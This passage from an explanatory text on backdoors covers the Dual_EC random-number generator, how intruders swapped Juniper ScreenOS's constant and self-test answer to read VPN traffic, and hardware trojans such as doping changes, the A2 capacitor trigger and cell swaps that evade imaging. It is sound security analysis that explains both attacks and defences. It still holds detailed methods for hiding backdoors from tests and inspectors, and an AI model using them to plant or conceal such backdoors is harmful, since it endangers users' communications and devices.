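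Anyone can check Shumow and Ferguson's result mathematically. For any points P and Q on this curve, there is a number d such that P = dQ. Whoever picks Q can easily know d by choosing it first and calculating Q from it. The resulting Q looks like any other point, so nobody can tell by examining it whether its author did this.

The claim that the NSA planted a backdoor in Dual_EC is an inference. Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that nobody has been able to determine how the agency generated its Q, and that the Snowden documents are strong evidence that it may have done so maliciously. The reported payment to RSA and the agency's effort to promote a slow generator also support the inference. This evidence shows what the agency wanted and makes the backdoor likely, but it doesn't demonstrate that anyone at the agency held d. The NSA declined to discuss the matter with Bloomberg.

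A designer can avoid this suspicion by showing where a constant came from, and Green suggests hashing an English phrase. A hash function turns any text into a number, and nobody knows how to find a text that gives a number chosen in advance. If Q came from a hash, its author could not have chosen d first and calculated Q from it. To find d, the author would face the same discrete logarithm problem as everyone else. Trying thousands of phrases wouldn't help, since the author still wouldn't know the d for any of them. Other people could repeat the calculation to confirm that the phrase gives Q.

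### Juniper's two safeguards

Juniper bought NetScreen for $4 billion in 2004. NetScreen's devices combined a firewall, which controls who can reach a company's network, with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts data as it travels over the internet. Bloomberg lists major banks, nine of the ten top telecommunications companies and the US Department of Defense among the customers. Juniper added Dual_EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, in version 6.2, released in October 2008.

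Juniper described two safeguards in a notice on its website in October 2013, after the *New York Times* article. First, ScreenOS used a Q that Juniper had generated itself, so an NSA secret that matched the standard's Q would have been useless against it. But this protects users only if nobody knows the d for Juniper's Q either, and Checkoway and colleagues note that Juniper has never shown how it generated the constant.

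The other safeguard was a second generator, an older design called X9.31. ScreenOS was supposed to use Dual_EC only to supply X9.31 with fresh starting values, and to output only X9.31's numbers. An eavesdropper would then never see Dual_EC's output, so even someone who knew d would have no Dual_EC output to multiply by it.

A coding error disabled X9.31. When a program requested random numbers, ScreenOS first called a routine that filled a 32-byte space in memory with Dual_EC output. It was then supposed to overwrite that space with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, using a counter to track its progress. But the first routine used the same counter and had already set it to 32, the value that marked the work as finished. ScreenOS therefore skipped X9.31 and returned the raw Dual_EC output. With the default settings, this happened on every request.

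The error is hard to see because the code that uses X9.31 is in plain view, and a reader has to look inside another routine to learn that this code never runs. Willem Pinckaers, a security researcher, found the error after Juniper's disclosure in 2015. Checkoway and colleagues admit that several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in this code had missed it.

Accredited laboratories also missed it when they tested ScreenOS for certification under FIPS, the US government's standards for encryption products. Green describes the process as testing individual algorithms and checking compliance with the rules. Such tests can confirm that Dual_EC and X9.31 each calculate correctly, as they did, without revealing that the finished device never uses X9.31. Testing the output for randomness wouldn't have helped, because Dual_EC's output looks random to anyone who doesn't know d.

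### From random numbers to readable traffic

An eavesdropper can use raw output only if the device reveals enough of it. Before two VPN devices can encrypt anything, they have to agree on a key using a protocol called Internet Key Exchange (IKE). In this Diffie–Hellman exchange, each device picks a secret number and sends the other a public value calculated from it. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value to get the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper can't calculate from the public values alone. The devices also send each other unencrypted nonces.

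A ScreenOS device took its nonce and its secret number from the same generator. An eavesdropper who knew d could recover the generator's state from the nonce, run the generator forward to the secret number, and calculate the shared secret. A second round of IKE then sets the keys for the actual traffic. The eavesdropper could decrypt this round with the keys from the first, repeat the attack if necessary, and read everything the two sides sent. The eavesdropper never had to send anything to the device, so the attack left no trace on it.

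ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, as most devices do, which are too short for the attack. Version 6.2 made the attack possible by sending 32-byte nonces. The first 30 bytes came from one Dual_EC point and the last two from the next, so an eavesdropper could easily use the last two to check each guess. IKE allows nonces of up to 256 bytes, but Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from going beyond 20.

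The order of the numbers also mattered, because an eavesdropper can only calculate forward. If the device generated its secret number before its nonce, the eavesdropper could use the nonce only against later connections. The IKE code does prepare the Diffie–Hellman value first, but version 6.2 also began generating nonces in advance, and it filled their queue before the queues of secret numbers. In a simple case, a newly started device stores outputs 1 to 4 as nonces and outputs 5 and 6 as secret numbers. Its first connection uses output 1 as the nonce and output 5 as the secret, so the eavesdropper can calculate the secret from the nonce.

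Checkoway and colleagues compared version 6.1 with version 6.2 and found that all the relevant changes arrived in the same release:

| Part of the system | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new starting values for X9.31 | The device's own unpredictable events | Dual_EC, with Juniper's Q |
| How often X9.31 gets new starting values | Every 10,000 requests | Every request |
| Counter and output space | Separate for each routine | Shared, so the device skips X9.31 |
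| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Preparation of nonces | When needed | In advance, ahead of secret numbers |

The attack needs the first four changes. The fifth lets an eavesdropper decrypt a single connection without having seen any others.

As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made the changes, and each could have an innocent explanation, even if together they may look planned. For example, preparing nonces in advance makes connections faster, and sharing a counter is a common bad programming practice. The researchers could examine only the finished firmware, the software installed on the devices. Juniper's internal emails and change records might show whether somebody designed the whole set, but the company has refused or failed to provide further details.

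A flaw in FortiOS, the software on another major brand of VPN device, is a reason for caution about inferring malice from a weak random-number generator. Green and his colleagues found that FortiOS used the X9.31 generator with a fixed key, and anyone who knows that key can recover the generator's state. They could calculate a device's secret Diffie–Hellman numbers from recorded traffic in about 15 seconds. The key was meant for testing, and it was in the product because certification rules require devices to test themselves while running. So carelessness can cause a flaw this disastrous, although Green doesn't rule out malice in either Fortinet's case or Juniper's.

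### The changes of 2012 and 2013

In 2012 someone replaced Q in Juniper's source code. The new Q first appeared in ScreenOS 6.3.0r12, released in August 2012, and 6.2.0r15, released in September. These dates are approximate because the files, the release notes and Juniper's website give slightly different ones.

The intruder had to make only one other change. ScreenOS regularly checked Dual_EC by running it on a fixed input and comparing the result with a stored answer. A different Q gives a different result, so the intruder replaced the stored answer, and the altered generator passed the check.

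Juniper built and distributed these versions as official releases. When it published its notice about the two safeguards in October 2013, it was already shipping somebody else's Q, so its claim that ScreenOS used Juniper's own constant was no longer true. Its claim about X9.31 had been wrong since 2008.

Someone also added a password to the code that gave full remote administrative access over SSH or Telnet. According to Bloomberg, it was disguised as debugging code. Checkoway and colleagues found the password in version 6.3.0r17, which they date to April 2013. Bloomberg's sources say the hackers added it in 2014, and CyberScoop also dates the later change to 2014. The firmware evidence seems stronger, because a small error in the release dates wouldn't explain a gap of at least eight months.

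The two backdoors carried very different risks for whoever planted them. Anyone who found the password could log in to any affected device, whereas reading VPN traffic required the secret d, much as using the XZ backdoor required a private key. Logging in with the password also left a small record, although Juniper warned that a skilled intruder could delete it. Decrypting traffic left no such record, and Juniper told customers they had no way of knowing whether anyone had read theirs.

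### How outsiders worked out what had happened

Juniper announced in a security bulletin on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS that could let an attacker log in as an administrator or decrypt VPN connections. Juniper urged customers to install new versions immediately. Fortune (2015) reported that the company had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. Juniper didn't explain what the code did.

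Security researchers linked the vulnerability to Dual_EC by comparing the last vulnerable version of ScreenOS, 6.3.0r20, with the corrected one, 6.3.0r21. Green credits Adam Caudill, Peter Bowen, H. D. Moore and Ralf-Philipp Weinmann with the discovery. Wong explains in *Juniper's backdoor* that they listed the readable text in both files and noticed that a few long numbers had changed. These were stored next to the constants of a well-known elliptic curve, and the researchers recognised them as part of Dual_EC. Juniper had already disclosed in a 2013 notice that ScreenOS used Dual_EC.

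The patch therefore revealed the backdoor, as software patches often reveal the flaws they fix. It also showed that the intruder had changed a constant and the expected answer to a test, but had not added a program to decrypt traffic. Juniper's own code already did everything else the backdoor required.

Checkoway and colleagues then tested whether the attack worked. They didn't know the secret d for Juniper's Q or the intruder's, so they generated their own Q and d and installed a modified copy of version 6.3.0r12 on a NetScreen device they had bought. Like the intruder, they replaced Q and the stored test answer. They also corrected a checksum, a number the device uses to detect damaged files. They set up three types of VPN connection, recorded the traffic and decrypted each connection using only its own packets. The test confirms that someone with the right d could have read customers'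 traffic, but it can't show that anyone did.

A VPN connection's exposure depended partly on its version of IKE and the options it used. Some VPNs rely partly on a password that both sides already share. The first version of IKE mixes this password into the encryption keys, so an eavesdropper also has to guess it, and a strong password would have kept the traffic safe. The second version uses the password only to confirm identities, which made it easier to attack. The first version also has a rarely discussed option in which each side encrypts its nonce, and this stopped the attack completely.

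Juniper's first patch restored its original Q but left Dual_EC and the X9.31 error in place. This shut out the intruder, but anyone who knew the d for the original Q would have regained access. After the press covered the researchers' findings, Juniper promised to remove Dual_EC from ScreenOS.

### Who changed the constant?

Unlike Jia Tan, the person who replaced Q was probably an outsider. Bloomberg, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, attributed the attack to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In its account, Juniper discovered in 2012 that hackers had stolen a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Juniper didn't realise that they returned soon afterwards and reached the server where it prepared new versions for release. It treated this intrusion and another in 2014 as separate attempts to steal trade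 secrets, and described them that way to the FBI and the Defense Department.

Two people familiar with the case had already told Reuters, in the article that Claims Journal carried in 2020, that investigators blamed the Chinese government, but they wouldn't describe the evidence. China's foreign ministry denies involvement in hacking and calls such accusations irresponsible without conclusive proof. In a July 2020 letter to Senator Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" but didn't name the country. The attribution to China is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

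### Why did Juniper use Dual_EC?

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked about the Juniper case. It remained unsolved after a two-hour hearing, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Juniper Code Hack Remains a Whodunit*. In June 2020, three senators and 13 representatives asked Juniper why it had quietly added an algorithm that probably contained a backdoor, and how somebody had later changed the key, as Wyden's office reported in *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*.

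Juniper replied by letter that it relies heavily on NIST's standards when it designs products, and that other large US technology companies had also used Dual_EC. The company said it doesn't put backdoors in its products and opposes any law that would require them. Reuters reported that Juniper also told Congress it had never investigated why it installed Dual_EC.

According to Reuters, Juniper had privately given a different explanation in 2016, telling the security researcher Andy Isaacson that Dual_EC had been a "customer requirement". SecurityWeek also reported that Juniper had added it at a customer's request but hadn't named the customer. Bloomberg's article named the Department of Defense, citing a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees. They said the department had made Dual_EC a condition for some future contracts, even though better-trusted generators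 were available. Juniper's engineers knew about Shumow and Ferguson's warning, and some were worried, but the company went ahead to satisfy a major customer.

These explanations are compatible. NIST's approval gave Juniper a respectable reason to accept Dual_EC, and the customer's demand would explain why it chose this generator out of the four. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, but their account fits the earlier message to Isaacson. The department wouldn't discuss its dealings with Juniper.

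Even if the department did insist on Dual_EC, that doesn't explain the other things an eavesdropper would have needed: the secret d for Juniper's own Q, a way around X9.31 and a long enough nonce. ScreenOS 6.2 provided the last two, and nobody has publicly explained how Juniper generated Q. A deliberate American backdoor would explain all of these facts, but so would a customer's demand followed by poor programming.

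Lawmakers also questioned the NSA. Wyden's staff say the agency told them in 2018 that it had written a report on the lessons of the Juniper case, and later told them it couldn't find the report. In January 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, ten members of Congress wrote to the agency, as Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Question NSA Over SolarWinds, Juniper Cyberattacks* (2021) reported. According to Representative Lynch's office, they asked, among other things, why the steps the NSA took after Juniper's disclosure hadn't prevented another attack through software updates. The NSA won't release its current rules on backdoors, but three former intelligence officials told Reuters that it must now weigh the possible damage before seeking one, and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary discovers and manipulates it.

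### Taking over someone else's backdoor

Debates about giving governments access to encrypted data have mostly concerned theft of the key. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted users' data but let the government recover the keys. Critics asked whether officials could keep those keys safe. Dual_EC works similarly if an agency knows the secret value d, because the agency can then read traffic that is secure against everyone else.

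The intruders at Juniper replaced Q, a public constant in Dual_EC, so they didn't need to steal anyone's d, the matching secret. The change gave access to whoever held the secret for the new Q and removed it from anyone who held the secret for the old one.

Suppose an intruder in the small example replaces Q = 5 with 7 and leaves P at 17. Dividing 7^5 by 23 leaves a remainder of 17, so the new secret is 5. From state 3, the generator now outputs 21, the remainder of 7^3, and moves to state 14 as before. The intruder calculates the remainder of 21^5 and gets 14, the correct state. The original designer still has the old secret, 7, so calculates the remainder of 21^7 and gets 10. The designer's predictions are now wrong, but users see only a different random-looking number.

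Dual_EC arguably made little difference, because the intruders already controlled Juniper's source code and could have planted any backdoor they liked. Juniper made a version of this point in its letter, writing that its use of Dual_EC neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of the break-in itself. Intruders also added a login password, a working backdoor that did not rely on Dual_EC, and Juniper took more than two years to find it.

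Dual_EC made the second backdoor much easier to build and hide. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding such a backdoor to a program that lacks one generally requires extensive changes, and each change increases the risk of discovery. At Juniper, the difficult parts had been in place since 2008. The intruders' new number was no more suspicious than the old one, because Juniper had never explained either.

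The Juniper case weakens the argument for NOBUS ("nobody but us") backdoors, because every company in the supply chain would also have to protect a public constant from tampering. Schneier's *More Detail on the Juniper Hack and the NSA PRNG Backdoor* quotes an early analysis which concluded that, if the NSA wasn't behind the change, an American backdoor had prepared the way for an attack on American interests. It isn't certain that anyone held the original secret value d, so it is safer to say that the intruders took over a weakness that may have been a backdoor.

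### What would have made it harder

If Juniper had derived Q from a published phrase, anyone could have recalculated it and compared it with the constant in each new release. That check would have exposed the intruders' Q in August 2012 and ruled out a secret d for the original constant. Comparing successive releases could also have revealed the change, but without a published derivation, an outsider wouldn't have known which Q was right or whether Juniper had a good reason to replace it.

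Several simpler changes would have blocked the attack even with a malicious Q. Checkoway and colleagues recommend hashing a generator's output before using it as a nonce, or using separate generators for public and secret numbers. Twenty-byte nonces alone would have stopped this particular attack. The researchers also recommend writing encryption code so that a reviewer can understand each part without reading the others, which would have made the shared counter much easier to notice.

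Better testing would have to cover the complete device. A tool that records which parts of a program run could have revealed that X9.31 never ran. Green suggests having a testing laboratory run live connections with a device and make it prove that it followed the protocol correctly, though he says this still poses many technical challenges. He and his colleagues are also working on computer-checked mathematical proofs that a generator's code meets its specification. Because Dual_EC's weakness was in its design, such a proof has to show that the output is unpredictable as well as that the code matches the design.

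These methods still assume some limit on what the attacker can change. Green gives the example of a device that encrypts correctly but leaks its generator's state through tiny variations in the timing of its messages. Someone with complete control over a product could build such a device, and no inspection of the random numbers would find the leak.

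## Hardware trojans: hidden circuits and the search for them

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It may act as a backdoor, for example by giving an ordinary program full control of a processor, or it may leak secret keys or make the chip fail early. Like other backdoors, it usually has a trigger and a payload. Researchers have designed trojans that pass the usual factory tests, and one team has had working chips made with a trojan inside. Others have shown that microscope images can expose many trojans, although taking the images destroys the chip. Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories. The two best-known reports of hidden functions in commercial hardware, from 2012 and 2018, are both disputed.

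### From design to finished chip

A chip consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A few transistors form a logic gate, which performs one simple operation. An inverter, for example, outputs 1 when its input is 0 and 0 when its input is 1. A processor has too many gates to draw by hand, so engineers describe what it should do in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. They also buy ready-made blocks from other companies. Design software translates the description and the blocks into a list of gates and connections, then arranges the gates on the chip using standard cells, which are small circuits with a fixed layout. The software produces a layout file that gives the exact shape of every part in every layer, and a factory called a foundry makes the chip from this file.

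Most design companies don't own a foundry. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020. A design therefore passes through several companies, often in different countries.

An employee of the design company can write a trojan into the circuit description and give it almost any function, but colleagues may read it. A supplier can hide one in a circuit block that the company buys. The maker of the design software could make it add gates that the designers didn't write. The company that arranges the gates, which may be a contractor, can add some of its own and can still tell from the original names what each part does. The foundry receives only the layout, so an attacker there first has to work out which of the unlabelled shapes matter. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans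 from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one employee with access to the files could make the change alone, as could an outsider who intercepted them on the way to the foundry. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, note that somebody could also swap the finished chip for a copy containing a trojan during assembly or shipping.

Researchers classify trojans by insertion stage, construction, trigger and payload. A trojan can be made of extra gates, a substituted standard cell, or the original transistors made from slightly different material. Some trojans are always active, while others need a particular input, a long series of events, or a certain temperature or voltage. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), the longer version of Becker's paper, describes an early design that gave an attacker complete control of a processor when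 it received a particular network packet. Another early trojan used about 100 extra gates to vary an encryption chip's power consumption in a pattern that slowly revealed the key. A third made transistors wear out sooner, but it was of limited use to an attacker because nobody could predict exactly when the chip would fail.

A trojan in a finished chip remains for as long as the chip is in use, whereas a software company can remove a backdoor with an update.

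### Why testing misses a rare trigger

Manufacturers test chips by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs with those the design should give. This catches a trojan that acts often. But suppose the payload acts only when two 32-bit numbers inside the processor have particular values at the same moment. That is a 64-bit trigger, with 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) possible combinations. If each test tries one random combination, the chance that N tests include the right one is approximately

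N / 2^64

as long as N is much smaller than 2^64. A billion tests have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of setting off the trojan. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try every combination once.

Test engineers look for manufacturing defects, so they choose inputs that exercise as many of the design's gates as possible. According to Becker and colleagues, this doesn't help much against a trojan added later, because the engineers generate their tests from a design that doesn't include its gates. Even if a test happens to set off the payload, the engineers may not notice. Yang and colleagues note that most harmless programs run the same way whether or not the processor has given them extra privileges.

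However, a complicated trigger needs more gates, which take up space, use power and show up in images. The doping trojan and A2 avoid this problem in different ways.

### A trojan in the doping

Pure silicon is a poor conductor, so manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants. One type of dopant supplies extra electrons and the other leaves the silicon short of them. A transistor can act as a switch because of how regions of the two types meet. Becker and colleagues realised that a foundry could use the wrong type in a few places and turn a switch into a permanent connection or a permanent break. An inverter altered this way always outputs 1. Its wiring and outlines stay the same, so it looks normal in ordinary microscope images. The method is practical, since some companies already use a similar one to stop competitors from copying their chips.

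The researchers applied this to a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Its last stage stores two 128-bit numbers, K and c. For each output, it adds 1 to c and encrypts the result with the standard cipher AES, using K as the key. Normally an attacker knows neither number. The trojan fixed all 128 bits of K and all but 32 bits of c, which left only 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possibilities for each output instead of 2^128. Someone who knows the fixed bits can try them all. To everyone else the output looks random, because AES produces very different results from inputs that differ by only a few bits, and it passed NIST's statistical tests for random numbers. Like Dual_EC, this generator is weak only against someone who knows a secret.

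The trojan also had to pass the generator's own test. Each time the chip starts, it runs the generator on a known input, reduces the output to a 32-bit checksum and compares this with a stored value. The intruders at Juniper had replaced the stored answer to a similar test, but here an attacker can leave the stored value unchanged. A 32-bit checksum has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the attacker can simulate the altered generator with different fixed bits until the checksum matches, which takes a few billion tries. The test still detects ordinary defects, so nobody has reason to suspect it. Intel had left out the usual test connections because they could have exposed the generator's secrets, so the self-test was the only functional check on the finished part.

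In a second design, the researchers altered two gates of an encryption circuit so that together they used about twice as much power for certain data. The circuit always computed the right answer, so functional testing could not have found the change. Someone who knew about the altered gates could recover the key by measuring power consumption. The common power-analysis attacks the researchers tried worked no better on the altered circuit than on the original.

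Both designs existed only as layouts and simulations, and Becker and colleagues did not work on Intel's actual layout. They also conceded in their 2013 presentation that the hardest part in practice would probably be understanding the target's design and test procedure.

Changing dopants has other drawbacks for an attacker. It can only alter existing transistors, which makes a sophisticated trigger hard to build. The generator trojan has no trigger and weakens every number the chip produces. Dopant changes are also not completely invisible. Yang and colleagues report that other researchers revealed them in 2014 by removing more of the chip's layers, down to the electrical contacts, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping at the wiring.

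### A2, a trigger that charges up

Yang and colleagues wanted a trojan that was tiny despite having a rare trigger. They targeted the single bit in which a processor records whether the current program has the operating system's privileges. The payload changes this bit, giving an ordinary program full control.

A digital trigger would have to count events, and the digital version that the team built for comparison needed 91 standard cells. A2 needs as little as one extra gate, because it counts with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The researchers connected the capacitor to a wire whose signal rarely changes in normal use. Every time the signal goes from 0 to 1, a smaller capacitor passes on a little charge and raises the voltage by

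ΔV = C_unit × (V_DD − V_0) / (C_unit + C_main)

Here V_DD is the supply voltage, V_0 is the main capacitor's present voltage, and C_main and C_unit are the capacitances of the main and smaller capacitors. If the main capacitor is nine times larger, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its voltage and the supply voltage. With a 1-volt supply and no leakage, the voltage rises to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.27 volts and passes 0.5 on the seventh step. A real capacitor leaks constantly, so occasional signal changes have no lasting effect. An attacker without special privileges can set off the payload by running a program that makes the signal change many times in quick succession.

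The team had the trojan built into OR1200, an open-source processor, and tested ten finished chips. The attack worked on all ten at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. The trigger needed about 7 to 14 signal changes on average, depending on the version and the speed of the signal. Five ordinary test programs never set it off at any of the temperatures. Leakage increases with heat, so an attacker could build a version that works only in the cold.

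A2 occupied less than 0.08% of the chip's area. In simulations its trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the processor used between 16 and 24 milliwatts when running ordinary programs, with variations of up to 3 microwatts. It delayed the signal it was attached to by about 1.2 trillionths of a second, in a processor with a clock cycle of 4 billionths of a second. Yang and colleagues concluded that detection methods based on power, temperature or timing would miss it. That is plausible, but they inferred it from these figures without running the detectors on their chips. The five programs tested are also a small sample of what a processor might run over its lifetime.

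Yang and colleagues' claim that imaging would have little chance of finding A2 is less convincing. They argue that the extra gate looks like any other in a chip with 100,000 of them. But someone who has the layout can see that no gate belongs there, and Becker and colleagues say imaging detects additional transistors and wires very reliably. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that A2 is easier to see in the wiring than a doping trojan, but harder to find by testing. They expected this to favor an attacker because every chip is tested, while few buyers can afford to take one apart.

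Yang and colleagues also considered ways to prevent the attack. One is to fill all the empty space on a chip with working cells, leaving no room for a trojan. This makes the connections harder to route, and an attacker could still replace any filler that the tests don't fully check. Another is split manufacturing, in which an untrusted foundry makes most of the chip and a trusted one finishes it. Existing versions move only some of the wires to the trusted foundry, and other researchers had worked out up to 96% of the missing ones. Yang and colleagues preferred to have trusted circuits monitor the processor for forbidden behavior while it runs. Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, later proposed a way to detect such analog trojans from within the chip.

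### What inspectors compare a chip with

To recognise a change, an inspector needs a trusted reference (a copy or design known to be clean). The available reference determines which insiders a method can catch.

Side-channel measurement looks for trojans through physical effects such as power consumption, timing, heat or radio emissions. The inspector gives the same inputs to a suspect chip and to a trusted one, known as a golden chip, and looks for differences larger than normal manufacturing variation. The first method of this kind needed a trojan to make up at least 0.01% of the circuit, but a single gate among 100,000 makes up only 0.001%. Golden chips are also hard to get. Inspectors usually confirm that a chip is clean by imaging it, which destroys it, so they must then assume that others from the same batch are identical. Imaging can't confirm that a chip is clean if the images don't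 reveal doping changes.

Some methods don't need a golden chip. One compares a chip's power use at different times, but it can find a trojan only if a test triggers the trojan. Designers can also build sensors into the chip, but the foundry makes those sensors and could tamper with them, and their readings usually have to be compared with a golden chip's.

An inspector can remove a chip's layers, photograph them with a scanning electron microscope, and compare the images with the layout file, which the design company already has. AI models have no equivalent of this file. A trojan appears in the images even when it is inactive, so a rare trigger doesn't hide it. But if someone added the trojan to the layout before the file reached the foundry, the chip will match the file. Inspectors can also examine only a sample, because the process destroys the chips. If someone has altered 1% of a shipment,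 a random sample of ten chips has about a 10% chance of including an altered one. Two non-destructive methods exist, but high-resolution X-ray imaging needs a particle accelerator and infrared imaging shows less detail.

Before manufacture, engineers can check a design against its specification by simulation or mathematical proof. This can expose a trojan inserted by a dishonest designer, supplier of circuit blocks or maker of design tools, but not one that the foundry adds later. Tools that treat every signal as 0 or 1 also can't represent a slowly charging capacitor, and simulating every voltage in a processor for thousands of clock cycles is impractical. Some researchers have proposed using software to replace the parts of a design that tests never exercise.

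### Forty planted changes in four chips

In 2023, Endres Puschner and five colleagues published *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, an unusually realistic test of imaging. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, team member Thorben Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and the layouts. They used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) manufacturing generations, where smaller numbers mean smaller transistors.

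The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts instead. This doesn't change the comparison, because the inspector looks for any difference between the chip and the layout. The other researchers then searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were. They ground and etched the chips, took several thousand images of the lowest layers, aligned the images with the layouts, and used software to compare the standard cells one by one.

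They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip, the smallest of the four. The software also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000, which is few enough for a person to check by eye.

The totals hide a weaker result. In 24 of the 40 changes, six on each chip, Moos had swapped one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues give separate figures for these, together with the results of their own improved method on the same images:

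| Chip | Swaps found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Swaps found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The original method missed half the swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. Six swaps are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. The usual 95% confidence interval for three out of six is about 12% to 88%, and even six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

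Laboratory conditions may have contributed to the misses. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The team thought a clean room, a microscope designed for chips and better software would help.

In another respect, the test was too easy. The swapped cells were chosen at random, without regard to whether they looked alike, and a real attacker would choose more carefully. The method also wouldn't have detected a doping trojan, because the images don't show dopants. And the team assumed that the original layout was clean, so the results don't apply to trojans that a dishonest designer put there.

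### Cells that look the same

Puschner's team couldn't tell whether the 28 nm misses were due to poor images or to cells that really look alike. Dorschel and colleagues, including three of the original six researchers, used the published images to find out.

They concentrated on vias, small vertical metal contacts that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they lined up up to 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and other random faults. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and calculated the fraction of dots that matched. In one pair, 12 of 16 dots matched, a score of 0.75, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

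The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three larger chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. Five pairs on the 28 nm chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 90 and 40 nm chips. Most of the similar pairs are logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Swapping one for the other reverses a signal without changing the wiring. Better images of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, because they don't show the features that differ between such cells.

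The improved detection method checks whether some other type of cell fits the image clearly better than the type named in the layout. Dust worsens the fit for every type, so it's less likely to cause a false alarm. The method found all 24 swaps, but on the 65 nm chip it misidentified bright imaging faults as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms. The researchers write that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but their own figures show a fall on only two. They also already had the 2023 results, while the original team had searched blind.

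Detection was much worse on the hardest swaps than on the original random ones. The method missed nearly all swaps between the identical pairs.

The team then used such pairs to add a trojan to Ibex, an open-source processor design, by swapping two cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version. After the swaps, the circuit that checks whether a program may perform a privileged operation always allowed it. They describe the result as visually undetectable, which is more convincing for the 28 nm version because no pair at 65 nm had identical vias. They did not manufacture the altered processors. The trojan has no trigger, so anyone who tested whether an ordinary program could reach protected data would find it immediately. The researchers say adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

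A designer can guard against these swaps by telling the design software not to use cells that have a double. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm library made the finished processor only 0.013% larger. The foundry can still put an excluded cell into the chip, but it will no longer look like the cell that the layout calls for. This defense works only against attackers who swap cells from the same library. Dorschel and colleagues accept that no practical defense exists against a foundry free to change anything, including the doping. They also expect look-alike cells to become more common as transistors shrink. Leading foundries are now several generations past 28 nm, and the study didn't test any of those newer libraries.

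### Disputed cases outside the laboratory

Fake chips do get into the supply chain. In 2010 US authorities charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling counterfeits, many of them destined for equipment such as train brakes and fighter jet radar. The case shows that someone can substitute a chip without the buyer noticing, but not that anyone has used such a substitution to plant a trojan.

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs announced that they had found a backdoor in ProASIC3, a chip with military and civilian uses. Customers configure the chip's circuits themselves and can lock the configuration to stop others from reading or changing it. The researchers found undocumented commands that worked through the chip's test connection, and extracted a secret key by analysing the chip's power consumption. They said the key gave access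 even to a locked chip. The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that it had not designed any feature to bypass customers' security. It said the key belonged to an internal factory-test facility, which it disabled in the chips it shipped.

Some early commentary blamed China, but the researchers had no evidence that a foundry had added anything. Critics thought the designers had simply left a test function in the product. The dispute is therefore partly about intent, as with the forgotten debugging access found in some software. If the function was a backdoor, the most likely insider was the chip's designer, and comparing the chip with its layout wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. Becker and colleagues evidently did not count this case, since they said in August 2013 that nobody had yet found a "real" hardware trojan.

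In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, which claimed that Chinese agents had got factories in China to add tiny chips to server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American company. The article relied on anonymous sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. In December Supermicro announced that an outside firm had examined its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

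Neither article produced an altered board that independent experts could examine. This matters more than it would for A2 or a doping trojan, because an extra component on a circuit board is far larger than a hidden gate, and an inspector can look for it by comparing the board with its design, without destroying any chips. If thousands of altered boards had been in use, one of the companies or researchers who looked for them would probably have found one. The lack of a specimen doesn't disprove the report, but it leaves readers to weigh claims from anonymous sources against on-the-record denials.

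The experiments show that trojans are possible, but not how common they are. A2 worked in real chips that its inventors had ordered for the purpose. The doping trojans and the altered Ibex processors existed only on computers, and Puschner's team searched for changes in layout files. There may be few real cases to find, because an attacker can usually get the same access more cheaply through software. But very few buyers take their chips apart, so a well-made trojan could go unnoticed for years.

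## Compilers that reproduce their own backdoor

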